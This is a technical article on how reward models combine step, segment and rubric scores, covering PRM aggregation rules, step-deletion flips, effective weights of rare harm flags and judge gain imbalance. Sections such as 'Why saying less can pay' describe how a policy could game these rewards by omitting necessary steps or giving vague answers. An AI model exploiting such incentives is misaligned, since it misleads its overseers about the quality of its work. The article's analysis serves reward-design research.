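Developers often turn a minimum into a decision by rejecting any output with a segment below a pass mark. If the scorer wrongly fails a sound segment with probability f, and its errors are independent, the chance of rejecting a sound output with n segments is

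1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If a scorer wrongly flags 1% of sound segments, a rule that rejects any output with a flagged segment will reject 33% of sound outputs with 40 segments and 63% of those with 100. If 1% of outputs are faulty and the scorer always catches the fault, only about 3% of the rejected 40-segment outputs are faulty.

To reject only 5% of sound outputs with 100 segments, the scorer would need a false alarm rate of about 0.05% per segment. Lowering the pass mark can achieve this, but it also lets more moderately faulty segments pass. Suppose sound segments have a true score of 0.90 and s is 0.1. A 1% false alarm rate corresponds to a pass mark of 0.67, and a 0.05% rate to one of 0.57. A dose paragraph at 0.05 fails under either mark. A moderately faulty paragraph with a true score of 0.60 fails 75% of the time under the higher mark but only 39% under the lower one.

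Scoring errors are rarely independent. For instance, a scorer biased against a certain style may wrongly fail many paragraphs of the same output. The false alarms are then concentrated in fewer outputs, so the rule rejects a smaller share of sound outputs than the formula gives. That share cannot fall below 1%, the false-alarm rate for a single segment.

### Why saying less can pay

A policy can gain by padding under the sum, and by leaving things out under the minimum or the product. In the earlier guide, 39 paragraphs score 0.95 and a necessary but difficult one scores 0.70. Deleting the difficult paragraph raises the mean by only 0.006, but it raises the minimum by 0.25, from 0.70 to 0.95, and the product by 43%.

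Deleting even a good segment raises the product. Removing a paragraph that scores 0.95, for example, raises it by about 5%. Under the minimum, deleting a good segment has no effect if the scores are exact. If the scores are noisy, it slightly raises the expected minimum, because one fewer segment could be scored too low by mistake.

At the extreme, this incentive favours an answer that says almost nothing. If a policy answers a request for a medical guide with a single paragraph telling the reader to see a doctor, and that paragraph scores 0.95, the minimum gives it 0.95 and Guide A 0.90, while the product gives them 0.95 and 0.015. Vague wording can also be rewarded, since a sentence that makes no definite claim gives the scorer little to mark down. The geometric mean removes most of the product's preference for short answers, but both it and the ordinary mean still rank this paragraph above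 Guide A. All these rules combine only the segments that exist, so they cannot penalise omissions unless the scorer marks down the remaining text for them.

### What happens when a solution loses a step

Zheng tested a small version of this problem with StrictPRMBench, which measures how often removing a reasoning step from one candidate solution changes which candidate a rule selects.

If the other scores stay the same, simple algebra gives the effect of deleting a step with score sₖ:

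- The product grows by a factor of 1/sₖ, whether or not the argument needed the step.
- The geometric mean rises only if sₖ was below the solution's geometric mean.
- The minimum rises only if the step was the sole one with the lowest score.
- The last step's score doesn't change, unless the deleted step was the last.

In Zheng's example, a solution has step scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. Deleting the step that scored 0.7 raises the product by 43%, from 0.454 to 0.648, and the geometric mean by 5%, from 0.821 to 0.865, if the other scores stay the same. But rescoring the shortened solution may lower the scores of later steps that relied on the deleted one, and this can outweigh the gain.

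Zheng started with sets of 32 candidate solutions that QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote for problems from GSM8K and MATH-500. The benchmark removes one step from a candidate, which leaves a checkable gap in the written argument but keeps the final answer the same. A PRM rescores the shortened solution, which then replaces another candidate in the set. Zheng counts a flip if the rule selects a different solution than before. Every rule is applied to the same candidates, edit and scores. Seven scorers and two problem sets gave 14 combinations.

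The product flipped more often than the geometric mean in all 14 combinations, and the difference was statistically significant in 11. The table shows how much more often the product flipped than each of the other rules, averaged over the combinations. The last column leaves out cases where the edited solution replaced the earlier winner under either rule, because that replacement alone would force a flip.

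| Product compared with | Extra flips, all cases | Extra flips, winners kept |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 9.6 points | 9.9 points |
| Minimum | 10.1 points | 9.0 points |
| Last step | 12.7 points | 12.3 points |

In the comparison with the geometric mean, every flip among the cases behind the last column selected the solution with the missing step.

The difference between the product and the geometric mean depended heavily on the scorer. On GSM8K, the product flipped 26.7 points more often than the geometric mean with InternLM2-1.8B, a general reward model adapted to score steps. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen PRM built to score steps, the difference was only 0.7 points. With the Qwen scorer and winners kept, five of 397 GSM8K questions flipped only under the product, and none flipped only under the geometric mean. On MATH-500, the counts were seven and one out of 302. Both differences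 could be due to chance (p = 0.06 and 0.07).

The Qwen scorer's accuracy on the unedited candidates gives no clear reason to prefer either the product or the geometric mean. The product's small lead on MATH-500 has a 95% confidence interval from 0.8 points in favour of the geometric mean to 2.0 points in favour of the product. The data therefore do not show that the two rules are equally accurate, or that a developer can switch between them without losing accuracy.

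Human ratings suggest that the flips often matter to readers. In 200 cases where the rules disagreed after a deletion, most raters preferred the geometric mean's choice in 113 and the product's in one. Most had no preference in 84, and raters were split in the other two. But Zheng selected these cases because the rules disagreed. In a separate sample of 420 comparisons from unedited sets, most raters had no preference in 374. The problem seems to arise mainly when a candidate lacks a necessary step, which may be rare among solutions a model writes normally.

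The scorers did react to some of the gaps. For all 14 combinations, deleting a necessary step raised the product less often than deleting a redundant one. The comparison used different questions for the two kinds of deletion, so differences between the questions may also have contributed.

Zheng did not train a policy and does not claim that policies learn to skip steps. Selection differs from training because a selector can only choose incomplete solutions already in the set, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning can come to write more of them if they earn a higher reward.

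### Passing every part of an examination

Examinations often set a pass mark on the minimum score by requiring students to pass every part. Test researchers have studied how well such rules separate competent students from others.

Möltner, Tımbıl and Jünger (2015), in *The reliability of the pass/fail decision for assessments comprised of multiple components*, analysed an examination in internal and general medicine and clinical chemistry at the University of Heidelberg. The examination had two written parts and a practical one, and students had to pass all three. Each part had a reliability above 0.75. Seven of the 147 students failed at least one part.

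The researchers used a statistical model to estimate how many students truly met the standard in all three subjects. Their estimates are shown below, converted to 1,000 students.

| | Pass all parts | Fail at least one | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly meet the standard | 943 | 34 | 977 |
| Truly fall short | 4 | 19 | 23 |
| Total | 947 | 53 | 1,000 |

The decision is correct for 962 students out of 1,000. That sounds excellent, but nearly everyone passes and nearly everyone is competent, so even unrelated decisions would often agree with the truth. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

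κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement here is 0.977 × 0.947 + 0.023 × 0.053, or about 0.926. Kappa is therefore (0.962 − 0.926)/(1 − 0.926), or 0.49, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa for the agreement between two equivalent examinations was 0.47. Only 19 of the 53 students who fail, or 36%, truly fall short.

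Möltner and colleagues attribute the low kappas mostly to the low failure rate. When few students fail, most of those who do are only just below the pass mark, so a small error is enough to move them above it. The rule that students must pass every part does add errors of one kind, because a competent student has three chances to be unlucky. The share of competent students who fail was at most 2% for any single part but 3.5% for the three together. Yet the single parts also had low kappas, and the combined decision had a higher kappa for consistency than any of them.

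Rare faults in AI outputs raise part of the same problem. If nearly all outputs are sound, a detector can be right 96% of the time and still be wrong about most of the outputs it rejects. The problem with borderline students may not carry over, because a paragraph that gives a dangerous dose can score far below an ordinary one. Where a fault scores relative to the pass mark therefore matters as much as how rare it is.

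Heidelberg students could also retake each part twice. They needed to pass only one of the three attempts, which is the same as applying the pass mark to their maximum score. Assuming that students learned nothing between attempts, retakes reduce the share of competent students who fail from 3.5% to 0.2%, but they also let more than half of the students who aren't competent pass. Repeated attempts make it less likely that a student fails through bad luck and more likely that one passes through good luck. The same would happen if a developer rescored every rejected output several times and accepted it after a single pass.

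### Comparing "and", "or" and "mean"

The Heidelberg analysis used a method that works for any such rule. Douglas and Mislevy (2010), in *Estimating Classification Accuracy for Complex Decision Rules Based on Multiple Scores*, applied it to the General Educational Development tests, an American alternative to a high-school diploma. The method fits a model of true ability and measurement error to the real scores. It then simulates many sets of scores that the same people might have obtained, applies the rule to each set, and counts how often the decision matches the one the true scores would give. Comparing the decisions from two simulated sets shows how consistent they are.

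Douglas (2007), in *A General Method for Estimating the Classification Reliability of Complex Decisions*, ran simulations that varied the number of tests, how closely they were related, and how many attempts people had. Adding the scores worked well in almost all conditions. Requiring people to pass every test often gave the opposite results from requiring them to pass only one, and the effect of using more tests on reliability depended on the rule. Decisions were more reliable when the tests were closely related.

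The choice of rule also changes who passes. *Combining Scores in Multiple-Criteria Assessment Systems* (McBee, Peters and Waterman, 2014) compares three rules for admitting pupils to gifted programmes. The "and" rule requires a pupil to reach the mark on every measure, the "or" rule on at least one, and the "mean" rule on average. Suppose three unrelated measures each have a mark that 10% of pupils reach. The "and" rule then admits 0.1% of pupils and the "or" rule 27%. Real measures are correlated, which narrows the gap, but according to a summary of the study in *The Limits of Multiple Measures to Increase Equity in Gifted Programs* (Long, Peters and colleagues, 2024), the "or" rule still admitted far more pupils than the "and" rule, and their readiness varied more.

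Long and colleagues applied 16 combinations of ability tests, achievement tests and teacher ratings to data on almost 41,000 pupils in seven school districts. None of the combinations selected pupils from different racial, ethnic and income groups in proportion to their numbers, because the groups' average scores differed on every measure. In a reward model, likewise, no aggregation rule removes a bias that the scorer applies to every segment.

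### What a step score means

A PRM's score of 0.8 for a step can be the probability that the step is correct, or the probability that a solution continuing from that step will reach the right final answer. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* notes that researchers use the term PRM for both kinds of model.

If each score is a probability of correctness, the product has a clear meaning. Let p₁ be the probability that step 1 is correct, p₂ the probability that step 2 is correct given that step 1 is, and so on. The rules of probability then give

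P(no step is wrong) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

This holds even if errors in different steps are related, because each probability already takes the earlier steps into account.

If the scorer instead judges each step on its own, the minimum is an upper limit on the chance that the whole solution is correct, since that requires the most doubtful step to be correct. The chance equals the minimum if errors always occur together, for instance because every step relies on the same reading of the question. For 40 steps at 0.90, the chance that all are correct is 0.015 (the product) if errors are independent and 0.90 (the minimum) if they always occur together. Real solutions probably lie somewhere between.

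Estimates of eventual success need a different rule. Suppose the estimates for one solution are 0.5, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.95 after its four steps, and those for another are 0.7 after every step. By the end, the first solution is much more likely to be right, yet the minimum ranks the second higher, 0.7 to 0.5, and so does the product, 0.240 to 0.228. Both rules lower the first solution's score for early uncertainty that later steps resolved. The last estimate is already based on the whole solution, so multiplying it by the earlier ones counts much of the same evidence again.

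Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Qwen make this argument in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025). Many PRMs learn from estimates of success because these need no human labels. A language model continues the solution from a given step several times (eight in the Qwen experiments), and the label depends on how many continuations reach the right answer. These labels don't reliably show whether the step itself is correct, because the model may recover from a wrong step or make a mistake after a correct one.

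Zhang and colleagues report that using the last score worked better than the product or the minimum for several PRMs trained on such estimates, but worse for PRMs trained on step labels from people or from a language model acting as judge. They add that relying on the last score departs from the original purpose of a PRM, which was to check the intermediate steps.

### The rules compared in best-of-N

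The same study's detailed results only partly support the argument. The table shows each rule's average accuracy over seven problem sets when used to choose the best of eight solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. Choosing the most common final answer, without any PRM, gave 66.2%.

| Scorer | Source of step labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Estimated success | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
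| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Estimated success | 63.9 | 64.2 | 63.4 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Estimated success | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Estimated success | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Estimates that a judge model confirmed | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | Estimates that a judge model confirmed | 68.5 | 69.3 | 69.2 |

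Using the last score was the worst rule for the two Qwen PRMs whose labels a judge had confirmed, as the argument predicts. But it was the best rule for only one of the four scorers trained on estimated success alone. For four of the seven scorers, the best and worst rules differed by less than one point, and the largest gap was 1.8 points. The choice of scorer made a larger difference than the choice of rule.

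Much of the average gap between rules can also come from a single set of problems. When RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B chose among solutions from a larger policy, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct, using the product beat using the last score by 2.8 points on average. The lead was 16.3 points on MMLU STEM, a set of science and mathematics questions, and averaged about half a point without that set. When the 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM chose among solutions from the same policy, the three rules were within 0.1 points of one another.

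One reason for the small differences is that the rules often depend on the same step. For four of the PRMs that the Qwen team examined, the final step, which usually contains the answer, had the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. In those solutions, the minimum was the same as the last score, and the product also depended heavily on it.

Final-answer accuracy is also an incomplete test of a rule meant to find faulty steps. The Qwen researchers read solutions that reached the right answer and found faulty reasoning in a substantial share of them, more often on harder problems. A rule that correctly rejects such a solution gets no credit for it, and loses accuracy if the solution it picks instead has a wrong answer. A scorer that overlooks the faulty steps can look better than it is.

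*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) has the broadest comparison that includes the mean. Its PRM reads each solution forwards and backwards, then mixes the two scores for each step. The paper tests four rules in 54 combinations of policy, scorer, training objective and problem set, with 8 to 128 candidate solutions per problem.

| Rule | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
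| Mean | 47.45% |
| Minimum | 47.34% |
| Product | 47.01% |
| Maximum | 45.88% |

The mean and the minimum performed almost equally well. The researchers used the minimum in their main experiments because one error can invalidate a whole proof. The maximum did worst overall, and in one combination it scored 25.0% while the minimum scored 33.9%. But the maximum had the highest average of the four with the smallest scorer and solutions from one of the policies. Pan and colleagues also got their best result with the maximum, but they used it to train a policy, so the two findings do not directly conflict.

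The mean performed about as well as the minimum here, but this is weak evidence about long outputs. Solutions to school and competition problems often have only a few steps. In a five-step solution, a drop of 0.9 in one step's score lowers the mean by 0.18. If s is 0.1, that is four times the noise in the mean, so dilution hides very little at that length.

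## Assigned, effective and fitted weights

A developer can also keep the average and give the most important component a larger weight. A rubric could make the absence of dangerous advice worth half the reward and divide the other half among twenty criteria for quality. The assigned weight sets how many points a component is worth, but the component's effect on the ranking also depends on how much its scores vary between outputs. The score for a harm that almost never occurs hardly varies.

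### Assigned weight and actual influence

Researchers who study testing call assigned weights nominal weights. A component's effective weight is the share of the variation in the total score that comes from that component. The distinction matters for school ratings, which many US states calculate as a weighted sum of indicators such as achievement and growth. *Nominal and Effective Weights of Composite Accountability Ratings* (Shear and Nath, 2024) applies the distinction to Colorado's system.

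NEPC, an education policy centre at the University of Colorado, gives the extreme example of a hypothetical district that bases half of each teacher's rating on classroom observations and half on value-added scores, which estimate the teacher's effect on pupils' test results. If every teacher gets the same observation score, the value-added scores cause all the differences between ratings, so their effective weight is 100%. Likewise, a rubric criterion that every response meets has an effective weight of zero.

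For a reward R = w₁X₁ + … + wₘXₘ, the effective weight of component i is

eᵢ = wᵢ Cov(Xᵢ, R) / Var(R)

The covariance, Cov, measures how much two quantities rise and fall together. The effective weights add up to 1. If the components are uncorrelated, eᵢ is wᵢ²Var(Xᵢ)/Var(R). If two components are correlated, the formula splits their shared variation equally between them, which is only a convention. Carlson (2014), in *What Differential Weighting of Subsets of Items Does and Does Not Accomplish*, shows that a component's unique contribution is unambiguously defined only when the components are uncorrelated.

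A component can also account for a larger share of the errors than of the true differences. Brennan (2016), in *Nominal Weights in Multivariate Generalizability Theory*, constructs a test with 100 multiple-choice questions, which carry 60% of the points, and four written questions, which carry 40%. The written questions account for 42% of the variation in true scores but 68% of the error variance, because with so few questions the errors have little chance to cancel. When two outputs are almost equally good, such errors can decide which one ranks first, so a noisy component may affect close comparisons more than its assigned weight suggests.

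### A rare harm with half the weight

Suppose a reward is the average of a quality score and a harm flag. The quality score has a standard deviation of 0.20, and the flag is 1 for a harmless output and 0 for a harmful one. The two are uncorrelated. If a share p of outputs is harmful, the flag's variance is p(1 − p), and its effective weight is

p(1 − p) / (p(1 − p) + 0.20²)

| Harmful outputs | Assigned weight of the flag | Effective weight of the flag | Groups of eight with at least one harmful output |
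|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 69% | 57% |
| 1% | 50% | 20% | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 50% | 2.4% | 0.8% |

The flag's effective weight shrinks further if harmful outputs also tend to have better quality scores, perhaps because they are more detailed. At a harm rate of 1%, it falls from 20% to 17% when harmful outputs have a quality advantage of 0.2.

A harmful output gets a large penalty even when the flag's effective weight is low. It loses 0.5 points of reward, five times the standard deviation of the quality half. In a GRPO group with one harmful output among eight, the flag causes about three quarters of the variation in reward. But at a harm rate of 1%, more than 92% of groups contain no harmful output. In those groups, the flag has the same value for every output, so it cannot affect their advantages.

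Raising the flag's weight would teach the policy little more about harm. To give the flag half the effective weight, a developer would have to assign it about twice the weight of quality at a harm rate of 1%, and 6.3 times at 0.1%. Even then, groups without harmful outputs would teach the policy nothing about harm. In a group with one harmful output, that output's advantage is already about −2.3 with equal weights. In a group of eight, it can't fall below −√7, or about −2.6, at any weight, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. To learn more about harm, the policy needs more groups that contain both harmful and harmless outputs.

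### Reliable rewards with a useless flag

A high reliability for the combined score can also hide the failure of a rare component. If errors in different components are independent, the formula in *Estimating the reliability of composite scores* amounts to

reliability of R = 1 − Σ wᵢ²Var(Xᵢ)(1 − rᵢ) / Var(R)

where rᵢ is the reliability of component i. The sum in the numerator is the error variance of the reward. A component that hardly varies adds little to it, even if its scores are pure noise.

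Suppose the quality score in the earlier example has a reliability of 0.90. The next table compares a perfect harm flag with one that marks the same proportion of outputs at random and so has a reliability of zero.

| Outputs flagged | Reliability with a perfect flag | Reliability with a random flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 0.01% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

At a rate of 0.1%, replacing a perfect detector with random guesses lowers the reliability by 0.02. At 0.01%, the change is too small to show after rounding. A developer has to test the flag separately by measuring how many harmful outputs it catches and how many harmless ones it marks.

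Choosing weights to maximise reliability favours the components with the least noise, which can reduce validity, meaning how well the composite estimates the intended combination. The test researchers Kane and Case studied composites of two tests, such as an essay and an objective test, whose intended weights were fixed in advance. Extra weight on the more reliable test tended to improve reliability and, up to a point, validity, but too much of it lowered validity. *On the relationship between maximal reliability and maximal validity of linear composites* finds that the same weights maximise both only when the tests are congeneric, which means that they measure the same underlying trait, though perhaps with different precision. Quality and harmlessness are different traits, so the most reliable reward could be one that gives almost no weight to a noisy harm detector.

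### Unequal gains in a judge's scores

Criteria in a rubric can have unequal influence even if they have the same assigned weight and responses meet them equally often. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* traces this to the judge's graded scores. Each criterion's score is the log probability that the judge assigns to "Yes" minus the log probability it assigns to "No", so a positive score means that "Yes" has the higher probability. The reward is the average score over all K criteria.

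The paper defines the reward gain of criterion k as

Δₖ = mean score of responses that meet criterion k − mean score of responses that do not

Meeting the criterion therefore raises the reward by Δₖ/K on average. A criterion on which the judge is very confident has more influence than one on which it is unsure. When the judge was Mistral-7B, a small language model, the gains averaged 22, with a standard deviation of about 9.

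If response 1 meets more criteria than response 2, the difference between their rewards has three parts:

R₁ − R₂ = B + G + E

- B, the base signal, is the average gain times the number of extra criteria that response 1 meets, divided by K.
- G, the imbalance term, adds up how far each gain exceeds the average over the criteria that only response 1 meets, subtracts the same total for the criteria that only response 2 meets, and divides by K.
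- E, the residual, contains the differences between individual scores and the judge's typical scores for met and unmet criteria.

Suppose four criteria have gains of 30, 10, 10 and 10, so the average gain is 15. Response 1 meets two of the criteria with a gain of 10, and response 2 meets only the one with a gain of 30. B is then 15/4, or 3.75, and G is (−5 − 5 − 15)/4, or −6.25. With no residual, response 2 wins by 2.5 even though it meets fewer criteria.

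The researchers tested two judges on two sets of responses. For pairs in which one response met more criteria, they measured how often that response had the higher original score.

| Judge | Dataset | Correct when G is positive | Correct when G is negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | PointRubric | 99.0% | 86.4% |
| Mistral-7B | RubricHub-6 | 97.2% | 75.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | PointRubric | 98.1% | 94.3% |
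| Qwen3.6-27B | RubricHub-6 | 98.3% | 89.9% |

A negative G always reduces the better response's lead, so the arithmetic alone produces some difference in this direction. The size of the difference depends on the judge, and the larger model made far fewer errors on the pairs with negative G.

### Why equal gains made the rankings worse

Rankings got worse under the obvious remedy, which is to rescale each criterion so that responses that meet it average 1 and the others average 0. This happened even though the researchers rescaled using the true labels, which a developer would not normally have. The share of groups in exactly the right order fell from 75.3% to 70.3% with Mistral-7B on PointRubric, and from 37.0% to 22.0% with Qwen3.6-27B on RubricHub-6. It also fell for the other two combinations of judge and dataset.

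Rescaling removes G but can enlarge E. Suppose the judge's scores typically miss their expected value by 3 points on every criterion. After rescaling, this error is 0.1 for a criterion with a gain of 30, but 1.5 for one with a gain of 2, which is more than the difference between meeting the criterion and missing it. A small gain can mean that the judge is poor at detecting whether a response meets the criterion, and rescaling then gives these unreliable scores as much influence as reliable ones.

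The researchers' own remedy, Dual-Center Clipping (DCC), limits extreme scores and leaves the gains unequal. It works on all the scores that a group of responses received for one prompt:

1. Sort the scores and split them into a low and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimises the total distance of the scores from the median of their cluster.
2. Raise every score below the low median to that median, and lower every score above the high median to that one.
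3. Average the clipped scores of each response over the criteria.

This needs no true labels. If the medians are c₋ and c₊, no criterion can change the difference between two rewards by more than (c₊ − c₋)/K. DCC ranked more groups perfectly than averaging the raw scores did in all four combinations, by 0.5 to 5.1 percentage points. Among pairs with negative G, it corrected 58 errors and introduced 24. Most of the benefit seems to come from limiting high scores, since clipping only from above ranked 1,004 of 1,964 groups perfectly, and the full method ranked 1,007.

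The gains were larger in training. The researchers trained Mistral-7B with GRPO on writing prompts, using three runs per method. On WritingBench, which is scored from 10 to 100, the untrained model got 43.3. Training on the raw average raised this to 45.8, and training with DCC raised it to 52.2.

In the ranking tests, however, the correct order depends only on how many criteria each response meets. A response that gives a dangerous dose but meets two trivial criteria counts as better than one that gives a safe dose and meets neither. DCC brings rewards closer to this count, so it can also weaken a useful imbalance between criteria. If a judge scores a dangerous dose extremely low, clipping reduces the penalty to that of any other clearly failed criterion. A developer can still assign the dose criterion a larger weight in DCC's final average.

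### When equal weights are good enough

Developers can fit the weights to human comparisons instead of choosing them. If dᵢ is the difference between two responses on component i, the Bradley–Terry model becomes

P(a person prefers response 1) = σ(w₁d₁ + … + wₘdₘ)

and the fitted weights are those that make the observed choices most probable. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* cites two systems from 2024 that learn weights from preference data, OpenAI's rule-based rewards and the multi-objective reward model ArmoRM.

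Older research on prediction helps explain why equal weights often do almost as well as fitted ones, as Meijer and colleagues report. Wainer (1976), in *Estimating Coefficients in Linear Models*, considers independent predictors, each rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Using a weight that is wrong by γ leaves an additional γ² of the outcome's variance unexplained, so small errors in the weights cost very little. If the correct weights are spread evenly between 0.25 and 0.75 and one uses 0.5 for all of them, the average loss is 1/48 per predictor, or about 2% of the variance. (Wainer's theorem gives 1/96 because the calculation leaves out a factor of two.)

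Rozeboom (1979), in *Sensitivity of a Linear Composite of Predictor Items to Differential Item Weighting*, points out that Wainer's assumptions can hold for at most three predictors. Independent predictors with weights averaging 0.5 explain at least a quarter of the variance each, on average, and four or more would have to explain over 100%. Rozeboom derives a more general approximation for the squared correlation between a weighted and an equally weighted total:

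ρ² ≈ 1 / (1 + v²(1 − α))

Here v is the standard deviation of the correct weights divided by their mean. The coefficient α measures the components' internal consistency. It is 0 when the components are uncorrelated and approaches 1 when there are many and they are closely related.

Suppose the components have equal variances and the correct weights are spread evenly between zero and some maximum, so that v² is 1/3. The two totals then correlate at about 0.97 with α = 0.8, and at 0.87 with α = 0. But if one of 20 uncorrelated components should have 20 times the weight of each of the others, the correlation is only 0.43. This could happen in a rubric with one item for a life-threatening error and 19 for style. Equal weights are also a poor choice when components conflict, for instance if more detailed answers are more helpful but also more often dangerous.

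Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, compares the two approaches on real data. The figures below are correlations between predictions and outcomes, and the fitted weights were tested on cases not used for fitting.

| Outcome to predict | People | Predictors | Equal weights | Fitted weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychiatric diagnosis | 861 | 11 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
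| First-year grades of graduate students | 90 | 10 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings of graduate students | 111 | 3 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

Fitted weights did better than equal weights only in the largest sample. In small samples, fitted weights partly reflect chance, which can't affect equal weights. Dawes estimates that fitting starts to help at roughly 15 to 20 observations per predictor. Dawes also stresses that predictors on different scales need rescaling before they are combined. Otherwise, a test score ranging from 500 to 800 would outweigh a grade average ranging from 3 to 4.

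Fitting weights for rubrics also brings mostly small gains. On PointRubric's test set, the reward-gain researchers compared equal weights with the benchmark's official weights (3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones) and with weights from a small trained network. They tested each set of weights with two judges and five ways of transforming the judge's scores, for ten comparisons. Learned weights beat equal weights in nine of them, but by less than two percentage points in all but two.

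The official weights lowered the share of perfectly ranked groups in four comparisons and left it unchanged in two. This is surprising because the correct order in this experiment was based on the official weights. Even weights that exactly match the intended importance can make a ranking worse when the judge's scores are noisy and its gains are unequal.

### Ten comparisons in ten thousand

The total number of comparisons is a poor guide to how well a developer can estimate the weight of a rare harm. Suppose a developer has 10,000 human comparisons, and only ten pair a response that contains the harm with one that doesn't. The difference in harm is zero in the other 9,990, so they contain no direct information about its weight. The developer therefore has only ten informative comparisons for this predictor, despite having far more than 20 observations per predictor overall.

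Suppose people reject the harmful response 90% of the time when the two responses are otherwise equal. The correct weight is then ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2. If the other components are equal in all ten comparisons, the fitted weight depends only on how many times people happened to reject the harmful response.

| Harmful response rejected | Probability | Fitted weight |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 35% | No finite value |
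| 9 times | 39% | 2.2 |
| 8 times | 19% | 1.4 |
| 7 times or fewer | 7% | 0.85 or less |

If people reject the harmful response all ten times, a larger weight always fits the data better, so the estimate grows without limit. Developers often prevent this by adding a penalty for large weights. With a penalty of w²/2, the fitted weight is 1.6, as if people rejected the harmful response only 84% of the time. The penalty pulls the weight of a rare harm strongly towards zero but barely affects the weight of ordinary quality, which differs in thousands of comparisons.

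Accuracy in predicting human choices, the usual check on a reward model, would hardly reveal the problem. Leaving the harm out of the model could change the prediction in at most ten of the 10,000 comparisons, or 0.1%. Even if people rejected the harmful response every time, the harm's correlation with their choices would be only about 0.03. Wainer recommends dropping predictors that have small weights and a low correlation with the outcome. Following that advice here could remove the harm from the reward.

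More relevant comparisons make the estimated weight more precise, but random sampling yields few of them. The standard error of the weight is about 1.05 with ten relevant comparisons. Reducing it to 0.25 takes about 180 relevant comparisons, which would require sampling about 180,000 in total at the original rate. Selecting or writing pairs in which one response contains the harm requires far fewer comparisons. If the model of people's choices is correct, adding such pairs makes the estimate more precise without biasing it.

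Selecting pairs does not correct errors in people's choices. If half of the people overlook the harm and choose at random, the whole group rejects the harmful response only 70% of the time, and the fitted weight approaches 0.85 however much data the developer collects. Choices also contain little information about severity. People may reject a response with a mildly wrong dose and one with a lethal dose equally reliably, so both errors would get similar weights. A developer who wants a larger penalty for the lethal dose needs another source of information about severity.

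*RUBAS* (Loye, Su and colleagues, 2026) trains language models that use software tools, and includes many harmful situations in the training data instead of relying on their natural frequency. Of the 2,353 training tasks, 2,000 are harmful and only 118 are benign, so safe and unsafe behaviour can be compared far more often than in ordinary use. The rubric covers safe choice of tools, safe tool inputs, safe responses and helpfulness. Each area has a fixed weight between 0 and 3 that depends on whether the task is harmful, sensitive or benign. The researchers chose these weights by testing alternatives.

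Training reduced the average risk score of Qwen3-8B on four safety benchmarks from 52.7% to 15.9%, while its score on a test of ordinary tool use fell from 83.7% to 79.5%. Training on the same kinds of tasks with a single safe-or-unsafe verdict from another model reduced the risk score less, to 26.0%, with almost the same score for tool use. The two rewards differed in both what they checked and how they combined the results, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the weights. If weights were chosen on such a mixture, their effective values would differ in ordinary use, where harmful requests are a much smaller share of the tasks.

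## What a segment scorer learns when only whole outputs are labelled

A segment scorer is often trained only on labels for whole outputs. For example, a reviewer may mark an answer as faulty without saying where the fault is. When the scorer is trained on these labels, the aggregation rule determines which segment scores change and in which direction.

### Bags, instances and the standard assumption

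In multiple instance learning, a labelled collection is called a bag and its unlabelled members are called instances. The standard assumption is that a bag is positive if and only if at least one of its instances is positive. Raff and Holt (2023), in *Reproducibility in Multiple Instance Learning*, give the example of a tissue sample, where one malignant cell is enough for a diagnosis of cancer.

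For a reward model, the bag is an output, the instances are its segments, and "positive" means faulty. The segment scores h₁ to hₙ are therefore harm scores, where 1 means faulty. Under the standard assumption, the true label of an output is the maximum of the true labels of its segments.

A clean label gives much more information about an output's segments than a faulty label does. If an output of 40 segments is clean, every segment in it is clean, but if it is faulty, any of about a trillion combinations of faulty segments could be the reason.

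### How each rule spreads a correction

Let H be the combined harm score and hᵢ the score of segment i. The usual training loss is −ln H for a faulty output and −ln(1 − H) for a clean one. Training changes each hᵢ in proportion to ∂H/∂hᵢ, the rate at which H changes with hᵢ. For a faulty output, it raises the scores with a positive derivative and lowers those with a negative one. For a clean output, it does the reverse.

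*A Comparison of Five Multiple Instance Learning Pooling Functions* (Wang, Li and Metze, 2018) derives these gradients for five rules. The table also includes the noisy-or.

| Rule | H | ∂H/∂hᵢ |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | highest hᵢ | 1 for the highest score, 0 for the others |
| Mean | Σhᵢ / n | 1/n |
| Noisy-or | 1 − Π(1 − hᵢ) | (1 − H) / (1 − hᵢ) |
| Linear softmax | Σhᵢ² / Σhᵢ | (2hᵢ − H) / Σhⱼ |
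| Exponential softmax | Σhᵢexp(hᵢ) / Σexp(hᵢ) | (1 − H + hᵢ) exp(hᵢ) / Σexp(hⱼ) |
| Attention | Σaᵢhᵢ, with learned weights aᵢ that add up to 1 | aᵢ |

The exponential softmax is the softmax-weighted mean from the medical guides example, with β = 1. The linear softmax instead weights each score by the score itself.

Suppose an output has four segments with harm scores of 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. The last four columns show the derivative for each segment.

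| Rule | H | Segment at 0.6 | Segment at 0.3 | Segment at 0.2 | Segment at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 0.60 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
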